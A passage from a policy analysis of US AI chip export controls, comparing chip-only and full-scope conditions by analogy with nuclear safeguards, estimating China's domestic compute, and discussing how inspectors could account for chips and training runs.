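The guidance applies worldwide and reaches chips that no American company sold, but it is not a full-scope condition, which would let a country keep its home-made chips and would regulate only the covered activity on them. Under the guidance, using an Ascend chip to forecast the weather carries the same legal risk as using it to train the country's most powerful model. A company that gives up its Ascends can train any model on chips that BIS permits.

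The nuclear equivalent would be to tell India that its Dhruva reactor is illegal and that anyone who services it may face prosecution. Full-scope safeguards would have let India keep running the reactor while inspectors counted the plutonium.

The two approaches also interfere with each other. Under a full-scope condition, a recipient would have to declare its domestically made chips so that someone could check how it used them. An operator that declared 10,000 Ascends today would be giving BIS evidence against itself. If the United States wanted such declarations, it would first have to waive General Prohibition 10 for declared chips or withdraw the guidance.

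The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights combined the legal claim with control over the work itself. It treated a foreign data centre as a "plant" and the weights of models trained there as the plant's product, so the weights fell under US rules if the centre's chips did. Since BIS claims authority over Huawei's chips too, a large unpublished model trained in Malaysia entirely on Ascends would have needed an export licence, just like one trained on Nvidia chips.

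On paper, then, the United States could reach most of a country's compute without asking for a full-scope condition, by treating every advanced chip as partly American. But the recipient would not have agreed to anything. Unlike a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, China has no duty to declare anything to BIS or admit its inspectors, and it rejects the legal claim. The rule would therefore have been close to unenforceable for work inside China.

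### The draft global rule of March 2026

After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, American officials worked on a replacement. Alper and Nellis reported in Reuters on 5 March 2026 that a draft would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, including to close allies, with stricter terms for larger installations.

| Size of installation | Terms in the draft |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possible exemption from a licence if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that stops them from joining a larger cluster |
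| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 chips or more | Possible requirement that the buyer's country invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees |

The reported thresholds are numbers of chips, not adjusted for performance. A hundred thousand H100s have 1.6 billion TPP, while the same number of Nvidia's Rubin chips have 14 billion. Unless the final text had corrected this, buyers of the newest chips would have got nearly nine times as much compute on the same terms.

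Under the draft, governments would have made the promises, as they do in nuclear trade. But the size of the order determined which terms applied, and nothing in the Reuters account suggests that the assurances had to cover chips from other sources. A country ordering 50,000 chips would have faced the same terms whether it had 400,000 home-made chips or none. Officials could have negotiated a wider promise in any one agreement, but the reported draft did not require it.

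Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the rule could help stop chips from being diverted to China. He also worried that the breadth of the licence requirements suggested officials meant to use them as bargaining power over allies. The Commerce Department denied that it was reviving the Biden approach and said its model was its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States. The investment terms support Khan's suspicion, because a Japanese company's stake in a Texas data centre, for example, would not affect who uses the company's chips in Osaka.

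BIS seems to have withdrawn the draft quickly. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that on 13 March BIS withdrew a rule it had submitted for White House review just over two weeks earlier. BIS had described the rule as a way to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and replace them with a more streamlined framework. The subject and timing make it likely, though not certain, that this was the draft Reuters had seen.

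The November rule puts some pressure on governments, though it did not set up a global system. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. A government can avoid these penalties by policing the American chips on its territory, regardless of what happens on other chips.

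### Proposals for full-scope conditions

Writers outside government have gone further. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), by a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, proposes an agreement modelled loosely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with one another, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut them. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and lose access to advanced chips.

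The safety standards would apply to "any frontier AI systems developed or deployed within their jurisdiction". They would cover the whole state, including models trained on domestically made chips, since the text does not distinguish between kinds of hardware. The supply of chips would depend on rules for all work of a certain kind, the same structure that the nuclear suppliers adopted in 1992. The standards are milder than a ban, since O'Keefe suggests testing models for dangerous capabilities and letting each member set its own policy for models that pose no large-scale risk.

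O'Keefe's plan addresses home-made chips only indirectly, covering them in principle but giving members no special means of finding them. He wants to reduce the chance that states outside the agreement will "indigenously develop" high-risk models, and he notes as an open problem that China is trying to build an independent chip industry. Members would find frontier developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing, and O'Keefe does not propose that members declare the chips they make or own. This monitoring would work for a start-up that rents its chips from Amazon, but it could miss a ministry that trains models in-house on its own chips. O'Keefe concedes that governments may find it harder to regulate their own projects than private ones.

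Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues had proposed something similar in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or projects, for meeting common standards. States could refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified jurisdictions and to import goods made with AI there. The import ban matters for domestically made compute, because a country that makes its own chips depends less on foreign ones but may still want to sell its products abroad. The scheme leaves out military AI, a gap similar to that in the Warsaw statement, which covers only peaceful nuclear activities.

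The broadest of these plans is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the Diffusion Rule's starting threshold, and move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Domestically made chips are central to the plan, because the cluster limit depends on computing power regardless of who made the chips, and monitors would also watch chip factories. The plan is closer to an arms control treaty than to a supply condition, because the two largest AI powers would accept the limits themselves instead of imposing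 them on customers.

### Conditions in force in December 2026

Suppose a company in Malaysia trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, for its own use and entirely on Huawei chips. The table shows how each measure would treat the run, depending on whether the company also imports Nvidia chips.

| Measure | Company that also imports Nvidia chips | Company that imports none |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for validated end users (rescinded) | Forbidden without BIS's permission, if the company had the status | Not covered |
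| Ascend guidance (in force) | Use of the chips probably unlawful, for this run or any other | Use of the chips probably unlawful, for this run or any other |
| November 2026 rule (in force) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Draft global rule (apparently withdrawn) | No reported term | No reported term |
| Chips for Peace, if Malaysia joined | Safety standards apply | Safety standards apply |

No American condition now in force is full-scope. BIS has never enforced a rule that regulates AI work regardless of where the chips come from, and the one it wrote bound only companies that sought a special status. The Ascend guidance applies to both companies in the table but has nothing to do with the size or purpose of the run. The Commerce Department's announcement did not spell out the requirements for G42 and Humain, so they might include a term on chips from other suppliers. Such a term would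 bind only those two companies, so other companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia could still train models on Huawei chips without breaking it.

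## Whether chip-only conditions can be sidestepped

A recipient that makes some of its own chips can obey an item-specific condition and still do what the exporter wanted to prevent. It can do this by displacement, moving its ordinary work onto the imported chips and using its own chips for the activity the condition covers. If displacement works well, the condition has little effect beyond changing which chips do which work.

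### The displacement argument

The argument has three premises:

- Compute is interchangeable, so the recipient can move work freely between imported and home-made chips.
- The recipient has enough domestic compute for all the covered activity it wants.
- It has enough permitted work, such as running chatbots or ranking videos, to move onto the imported chips.

If a ban applies only to imported chips, the recipient can still spend as much compute as it wants on the covered activity, up to its total domestic compute. The amount of compute it imports does not change this limit, provided the imported chips can take on all the permitted work.

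The imaginary country has 400,000 domestic chips (D) and 600,000 imported chips (E), measured in H100-equivalents. If it wants 300,000 for large training runs, it can use only domestic chips and the ban changes nothing. If it wants 500,000, it can use only the 400,000 domestic chips, so the ban removes 100,000, a fifth of what it wanted.

That comparison is with an unconditional sale, but an exporter should also compare the result with no sale at all. Suppose the country has 300,000 chips' worth of permitted work that it refuses to give up. Without imports, that work takes up most of its domestic chips and leaves 100,000 for large training runs.

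| Compute wanted for the covered activity | No imports | Imports with a chip-only ban | Imports with no condition | Imports with a full-scope ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| 500,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 0 |

In the second row, the sale quadruples the covered activity even though none of the imported chips are used for it, so by this measure the exporter would have done better not to sell them.

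The result depends on which work the country would cut when compute is short. If large training runs came first, as they might in a military programme, the country would already be using min(X, D) for them without any imports, and the sale would add only permitted work. The result also depends on the size of the permitted workload. If that workload needed 700,000 chips, 100,000 chips' worth would run on the home-made chips, leaving 300,000 of them for the covered activity.

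### Freed uranium and the India deal

Nuclear suppliers had the same argument over the exemption for India, which critics said would free Indian uranium for weapons. In December 2005, the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam had written that India should classify as many power reactors as possible as civilian, fuel them with imports and keep its own uranium for weapons plutonium.

*Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2006) estimated how much weapon-grade plutonium India could make if it imported uranium. By its estimate, India needed about 475 tonnes of uranium a year and mined less than 300, drawing the rest from old stocks. The weapons reactors used only about 35 tonnes. But India could also make weapon-grade plutonium in the power reactors it was keeping outside safeguards, by taking the fuel out early. This uses about seven times as much uranium for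 the same electricity, which is difficult for a country short of uranium. Mian and colleagues calculated that, with imports, India could make up to 200 kg a year this way, against roughly 30 kg from its two research reactors. Each 100 tonnes of freed uranium would yield about 90 kg, enough for some 22 warheads at 4 kg each.

Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment, who had advised the US government on the deal, replied in *Atoms for War?* (2006) that uranium did not limit India's arsenal. India had reserves of about 78,000 tonnes. It would need at most about 30,000 tonnes to use a quarter of the core in each of its eight unsafeguarded power reactors for weapons plutonium, and to run its research reactors as well, over the reactors' remaining lives. That would produce enough plutonium for more than 2,000 warheads. In his view India had chosen a small arsenal, and imports would let it generate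 more electricity.

In the formula's terms, Tellis argued that X was well below D and that India would put weapons first when using its uranium. The critics could answer that unmined ore was no use and that India was mining too slowly to run its reactors at full power. They were right that the deal did nothing to stop India from using freed uranium for weapons, but Tellis has so far been closer on what India would do. At 200 kg a year, India would have added about three tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium since 2010, roughly four times the stock that IPFM estimates it holds today.

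The case for displacement is stronger for uranium than for chips in one respect, because natural uranium from Kazakhstan is the same as natural uranium from an Indian mine, while an Ascend is a worse chip than an H200. It is weaker in another, because a government can decide that it has enough warheads, but no AI developer has yet decided that it has enough compute.

### Quality of home-made chips

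If domestic chips are worse at large training runs than their specifications suggest, D is smaller than it looks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. At that rate, the imaginary country's 400,000 domestic chips would count as 240,000.

| Compute wanted | Left by the ban, full-value chips | Left by the ban, chips worth 60% | Removed by the ban at 60% |
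|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 300,000 | 240,000 | 60,000 |
| 500,000 | 400,000 | 240,000 | 260,000 |

The ban now removes a fifth of the covered activity in the first row, where it previously had no effect, and more than half in the second. For a country that wants 300,000, the ban has no effect only if domestic chips are worth at least 75% of their nominal value.

The 60% discount is doubtful because the conversion to H100-equivalents has already marked the 910C down. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counts 650,000 of them as about 499,000 H100s, or 77% of an H100 each. A chip that performs at 60% of an H100 therefore delivers 78% of its nominal value, which reduces the 400,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000, just enough for a run that needs 300,000. But DeepSeek's figure seems to describe running finished models. Training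 on tens of thousands of linked chips is harder, since one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up the rest, so the chips could well deliver 60% of their nominal value or less in training.

Chinese developers' choices are consistent with a large penalty for switching away from American chips. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) reports that they trained 100 of their 103 models from 2024 on American hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. More recently, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* cites reporting that Kimi K3's developer trained it on restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips, at least partly in China.

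But a company that can get Nvidia chips will use them even if it could manage without them, so choosing Nvidia does not show that Chinese chips can't do the work. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, a chip-only ban makes large training runs slower and more expensive but does not prevent them.

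Some domestic chips are also poorly suited to training. Epoch AI expects half of the 1.5 million chips that Huawei makes in 2026 to be the Ascend 950PR, which has slower memory and is designed for the stage of running a model in which it reads the user's input. Each 950PR is equivalent to about half an H100, so the 750,000 chips amount to roughly 380,000 H100-equivalents, or about 43% of Huawei's output by that measure. Without restrictions, a company would train on H200s and run its models on 950PRs. A ban on large training runs on H200s pushes it to do the reverse, which makes both tasks somewhat less efficient.

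### China's output and stock of compute

China is the only recipient that makes large numbers of its own AI chips. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports figures from the market research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. The five largest Chinese makers together held 47% of the market, with Huawei at 28%, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head at 7%, Cambricon at 5%, Kunlunxin at 4% and Hygon at 3%. In July, Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) put the domestic share at more than half.

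These are shares of the number of chips, and Chinese chips are mostly weaker, so the domestic share of new compute is probably lower. Epoch AI counts Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 as 880,000 H100-equivalents.

Forecasts of Chinese output have tended to be too low. In June 2025, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). Epoch AI now puts the 2025 figure at 800,000. In January 2026, *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), forecast that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s that year. The H200 and the H100 have the same processing performance, so Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone is more than twice as high. One of the two forecasts that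 CNAS averaged assumed that a shortage of fast memory would limit all production. Huawei avoided part of the shortage by using slower memory in the 950PR.

After the revision, a year of Chinese output is about equal to the 890,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS estimates the January rule would let China buy.

China's total stock matters more than a single year's output, since a chip lasts for several years. ChinaTalk estimated the stock in April 2026.

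| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Would a condition on new sales to China cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 | No |
| Legal imports before the H200 | 460,000 | No |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | No |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | No, though the November rule restricts rentals at larger sites |

These estimates are all rough. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total of 2.8 million, and its figures for smuggling and rentals are the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median for smuggling, 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

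Chinese-made chips make up about a third of ChinaTalk's total and half of the 1.8 million located in China. Smuggled chips and earlier imports also count in the displacement argument, because the United States sold the older chips without any limit on training, and a company that has bought smuggled Blackwells will not follow licence terms. D, the compute that the condition does not cover, is therefore about 1.8 million. If China bought all 890,000 H200s that the rule allows, a condition on them would cover about a third of the compute in the country.

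IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* finds that the same sales would raise China's processing power by over 250% compared with its projected 2026 baseline. That baseline must be close to one year's domestic production, because 890,000 chips would increase a stock of 1.8 million by only about half. The sales would still add a lot of processing power, and most of their contribution to covered activity could come from the other chips they free up.

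D might not keep growing at its present rate. Huawei made much of its recent output with foreign memory and processor dies that it had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

### Domestic compute and the size of a training run

A developer with fewer chips can complete the same training run by running them for longer. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's own data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. At 35% of full speed, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the starting threshold in the Diffusion Rule, in about six weeks. With the further 60% discount for quality, the run would take about ten weeks. China could exceed that threshold at one site without imported chips, unless training on Ascends goes much worse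 than the discount implies.

A chip-only condition would be a real constraint on a Chinese developer that wanted to do a run on the scale of the largest American sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. To build a cluster of that size, the developer would need most of the compute in China that isn't subject to American conditions, much of which is in old or unsuitable chips.

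Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNN that there was "plenty of computing power in China already" (Euronews, 2025). In April 2026 he said that China could train a model on the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to FinanceFeeds' *NVIDIA CEO Says China Possesses Sufficient Computing Power To Develop Mythos-Style AI*. Huang sells chips and was arguing against restrictions on them. If he is right, a ban on using Nvidia's chips for such training would achieve almost nothing, because Chinese developers could use the computing power they already have.

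CNAS replies that Chinese AI companies say the chip shortage is the main thing holding them back. The two claims are compatible. A company can have enough chips to train one very large model but not enough to serve its users at the same time. Imported chips help such a company most, because it can use them to serve users and use its other chips for training.

#### Several sites

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes China's domestic chip supply as split among developers and high in defects, which makes large-scale training much more difficult, though not impossible. If four companies each have 100,000 of the imaginary country's home-made chips, no single run can use all 400,000 unless the companies cooperate and connect their sites.

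Connecting separate data centres for training has become easier. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. Its researchers have also published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains on its own for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. If two sites exchange one terabyte of updates every three hours over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, each transfer takes about 13 minutes. Even if the chips sit idle during the transfer, the sites lose only about 7% of their time. Developers have tested such methods mainly on models much smaller than the largest ones, and a model trained this way may be somewhat worse. Dispersal is therefore a drawback of displacement for the recipient, but probably a moderate one.

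Chinese companies seem able to use rented compute abroad for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in communicating with China. Chips in one Malaysian building exchange data with one another, so the developer in Beijing only has to send the training data and collect the model. The November rule's threshold for rentals applies to such runs, so they are a reason to keep that rule and do not add to D.

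#### Less compute for the same capability

Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute required had halved about every eight months over the previous decade. At that rate, a model that takes 500,000 chips to train today would take 400,000 in less than three months, and the imaginary country could then train it entirely on home-made chips. If each home-made chip does only 60% as much work as an exported one, the wait is eight or nine months.

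A chip-only condition can at best delay a recipient that wants a particular capability, such as skill at finding flaws in software. A recipient that wants to match the leading American developers needs more and more compute, because those developers benefit from the same efficiency improvements and keep adding chips. The condition is therefore more useful to an exporter that wants to keep its lead than to one that wants to keep recipients from gaining a specific dangerous ability. Full-scope conditions that cover only runs above a fixed number of operations have a related weakness, because a run below that threshold will eventually be enough to train a model with that ability.

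### Moving work between owners

Displacement is simplest within one company. Alibaba, for example, can run its shopping assistant on H200s and train models on its own T-Head chips. Displacement between companies is less automatic, because a state laboratory benefits from the Ascend chips Alibaba frees up only if Alibaba rents, sells or gives them to the laboratory.

A market for compute would cause some of this displacement. When one large customer moves to imported chips, the price of renting domestic ones falls and others can afford more of them. The Chinese government can also intervene directly. Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options* cites reporting in The Wall Street Journal that officials were overseeing who got the remaining high-end chips and favouring Huawei's. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration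 or Autonomy?* reports that Beijing authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s and considered attaching a quota of domestic chips to every order. Beijing's purpose was presumably to support its chipmakers, but such a quota would leave every importer holding both kinds of chip, which makes displacement easiest.

Moving the permitted work to Nvidia chips is relatively easy, because most developers already write their software for them. The covered training is harder to move because it has to run on Huawei's less mature software, and engineers may need months to adapt it.

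Imports could also weaken displacement over time by taking customers from domestic chipmakers, though this looks unlikely in the next few years. If every H200 sold in China meant one fewer Ascend, D would shrink as E grew. But AI Frontiers notes that Chinese production, limited by memory supply, falls far short of demand, so Huawei can probably sell everything it makes.

All of this assumes that recipients obey the condition on the imported chips. CNAS and IAPS both conclude that nobody can reliably check how a Chinese company uses them. A company that expects to get away with a forbidden run on H200s has no reason to move it to Chinese-made chips. Better checks on the imported chips would therefore push some covered activity onto Chinese-made ones, which would offset part of the gain from those checks.

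### Recipients for whom the argument holds

The argument holds for China over a wide range of training runs. China has around 1.8 million H100-equivalents that conditions on new sales would not cover, a huge amount of permitted work, and a government able to direct chips to the users it prefers. A chip-only condition would probably constrain China only on runs that need a cluster close to the size of the largest American ones, though it would make smaller runs slower and more expensive. The H200s would also free other chips for training, which is a reason to give more weight to the number sold than to the terms of sale.

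Sidestepping a chip-only condition fails for nearly every other country. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia make no AI chips, so min(X, D) is close to zero, and a condition on their imports covers almost everything they could train on at home. The same is true for most US allies. South Korean companies such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI and Japan's Preferred Networks design AI chips, but in numbers far too small to matter for large training runs. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but for foreign customers. For these countries, an item-specific condition covers nearly as much as a full-scope one and requires much less of them.

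A country without a chip industry could acquire a D by buying from Huawei. AI Frontiers reported in December 2025 that Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips and was unlikely to start until it had met domestic demand. A first order would change little. If Malaysia spent the whole $494 million of its proposed project on Ascend 950DTs at about $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes, it would get about 25,000 chips, or 12,500 H100-equivalents. At 35% of full speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take them about nine months. A few orders of that size, or one several times larger, would put Malaysia in the position of the imaginary country, and conditions that now cover nearly all of its compute would begin to leave room for displacement.

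## What full-scope conditions would require inspectors to know

If Malaysia built a large cluster of Huawei chips, a full-scope condition would treat a training run there like a run on Nvidia chips, so a developer would gain nothing by moving work between the two. To enforce this, inspectors would have to confirm that the country's declared chips were in the right place and doing the declared work (correctness), and that it had no undeclared chips (completeness). Completeness is a small problem under an item-specific condition because the exporter knows how many chips it sold. Under a full-scope condition, it is harder to check than correctness, as the IAEA learned in Iraq.

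### Accounting for nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors check correctness mainly through material accountancy, a form of bookkeeping that compares the amount of material recorded at a site with the amount actually there, as at the plutonium store described earlier. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a textbook on IAEA safeguards (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), calls it a "fundamental safeguards measure". The operator's staff measure the material, and inspectors check a sample of their measurements. The IAEA calls the difference between the recorded and measured amounts "material unaccounted for".

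The store was 2 kg short, well under the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA calls a significant quantity. (For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235.) The reliability of such a comparison depends on measurement error. If inspectors accept false alarms in 5% of cases where nothing is missing and want a 95% chance of noticing a real loss, then under the usual statistical assumptions the smallest loss they can detect is about 3.3 times the standard error of the whole balance. To detect a loss of 8 kg, they need a standard error of at most 2.4 kg. At that level of error, they would raise the alarm at about 4 kg, so a 2 kg gap would not trigger it.

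A storage site full of sealed containers can meet that standard easily. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in solution. A 1% measurement error is 80 kg, so an annual balance would reliably reveal only losses above about 260 kg. The IAEA compensates with cameras, seals, continuous monitoring and more frequent balances.

### A ledger for chips

Inspectors could keep the same kind of ledger for chips. Suppose that in one year the imaginary country makes 150,000 H100-equivalents and imports another 200,000, while 50,000 break down or go out of service.

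| Line in the ledger | Plutonium store (kg) | Country's chips (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Made during the year | 0 | 150,000 |
| Received or imported | 20 | 200,000 |
| Shipped or retired | 15 | 50,000 |
| Expected closing inventory | 105 | 1,300,000 |
| Found by inspectors | 103 | 1,260,000 |
| Unexplained difference | 2 | 40,000 |
| Significant quantity | 8 | 37,000 |

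Governments have not agreed on a significant quantity for compute. The figure of 37,000 is the number of H100s that could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 35% of full speed, so it would suit a regime in which inspectors visit every 90 days. If they came once a year, about 9,200 chips would be enough, because a hidden cluster could run for longer. The IAEA applies similar reasoning to separated plutonium, which it checks about monthly because a state could turn it into a weapon within weeks.

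Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They come in whole units with serial numbers, so there is no measurement error, and honest books should balance exactly. Errors come from the records instead. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from one category, inflating its estimate of the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. The same percentage error in the imaginary country's books would be 65,000 H100-equivalents, nearly two significant quantities. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since Epoch AI's low and high estimates for China differ by about 35 significant quantities.

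Checking declared chips takes little work. If the country had registered 1.3 million chips of H100 size and secretly moved 37,000 of them, inspectors who asked to see 104 registered chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing chips. They would need to identify each chip reliably and arrive before anyone could bring the missing ones back. Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply the same arithmetic to tampering in *Part III* and find that testing one in every thousand finished devices gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. But even if inspectors checked every registered chip, they would learn nothing about chips that were never registered.

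### A ledger for hours

A full-scope condition limits training runs, so inspectors cannot establish compliance just by locating the chips. Nuclear safeguards apply to plutonium itself, which detectors can identify by its radiation, and dust in a plant can show what the operator processed there years ago. A chip that trained a forbidden model last week looks the same as one that ranked videos, because the software determines whether a computation is a covered run and leaves no mark on the hardware. Inspectors therefore also need a ledger that accounts for the hours the chips ran.

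In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe compute accounting, in which inspectors measure how many hours the chips were active, for instance with electricity meters, and work out how many of those hours the declared work explains. In the simplest version, inspectors estimate the explained hours by dividing the declared number of operations by the number a chip could perform in an hour at a realistic best efficiency.

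Suppose an operator declares a run of 10²⁶ operations on 40,000 H100s, and the meters record 80 million chip-hours. If inspectors assume that a good operator reaches 50% of full speed, the run accounts for only 56 million of them. The other 24 million could have gone to an undeclared run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations or more. But an honest operator whose software reached only 35% would show the same gap. Baker and colleagues report that real utilisation varies from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the software. They suggest helping honest operators become more efficient, comparing power patterns with those expected from the declared work, and rerunning random pieces of that work on trusted computers to check that the results match. Even so, they expect measurements from outside the chip to leave significant error bars, so the method is better suited to catching large undeclared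 runs than small ones.

Software can also sort jobs by type without knowing their content. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Those results came from cooperative settings, and researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers against operators who try to fool them. Even at 95% accuracy, most flags can be wrong when violations are rare. If 20 of 1,000 jobs are undeclared training and the classifier mislabels 5% of both training and other jobs, it flags 19 of the 20 along with 49 other jobs, so fewer than three in ten flags are correct. Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detection by power use alone.

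### Looking for chips outside the ledger

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the verification of AI agreements into controlling declared sites, controlling new chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first of these to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. They add that the search is much easier if inspectors control the supply of new chips, because they then need to find only hidden chips that already existed when the agreement began.

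#### Factories and their suppliers

Several proposals therefore start with chip production. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would monitor chips from fabrication through sale and transfer to installation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes creating a registry of chipmakers' production volumes, specifications and sales, and tracking key manufacturing inputs.

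Inspectors in a chip factory can count silicon wafers, but the number of working chips depends on the yield, the share of processors that come out usable. Suppose the imaginary country's 150,000 H100-equivalents are 300,000 chips of half an H100 each, cut from 10,000 wafers that each hold 60 processors. That implies a yield of 50%. If the true yield were 60%, the factory would have made 360,000 chips, and 30,000 H100-equivalents, most of a significant quantity, would be missing from the ledger.

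Inspectors can narrow the range with data from other suppliers. If each chip needs four stacks of fast memory and the country bought 1.25 million stacks, it could have finished at most 312,500 chips, whatever the factory's yield. Packaging plants, which join processors to memory, provide another count. These checks are strongest when the supplier is foreign. If a chipmaker switches to its own memory, as Huawei has begun to do, foreign suppliers can no longer provide the memory count. A secret factory is a smaller worry for now, since Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert plant for frontier chips would be too large and complex to be feasible.

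#### Power, cooling and satellite images

Large data centres are hard to hide because their chips turn a great deal of electricity into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how detection changes with a site's size when nobody is trying to conceal it.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What images from above show | Detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | Reliable |
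| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | Not feasible |

The 10 MW limit comes mainly from one image classifier, which found every data centre in its sample above that size and none below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if a state were actively hiding its sites, nobody could fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes a cluster of 37,000. They think a site at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

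Two trends make the limit less useful over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site filled with chips three years newer than the H100 holds about 41,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the 90-day run. Algorithms also keep improving. At the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the work that takes 37,000 chips today will take 10,000 in about 15 months. However, a country whose home-made chips are less efficient than Nvidia's would need more power for the same work, so its hidden sites would be easier to find.

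Satellite images already work well for checking what companies say about sites they have announced. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with announcements for sites in the Emirates and in Memphis and finds that official timelines and permits did not reliably match activity there. Epoch AI's researchers also use land-use maps and permits for gas turbines, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's public catalogue covers only large sites, which house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, by Koopmanschap and Barten's count. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Many of the remaining 4.5 million probably belong to ordinary small buyers, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million would still be unaccounted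 for after further tracing.

#### Records and people

Cloud companies record which customer used which chips, and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring today, but they do not cover organisations that run their own machines. In the imaginary country, the records would leave out the state laboratories, which hold much of the compute that an item-specific condition misses.

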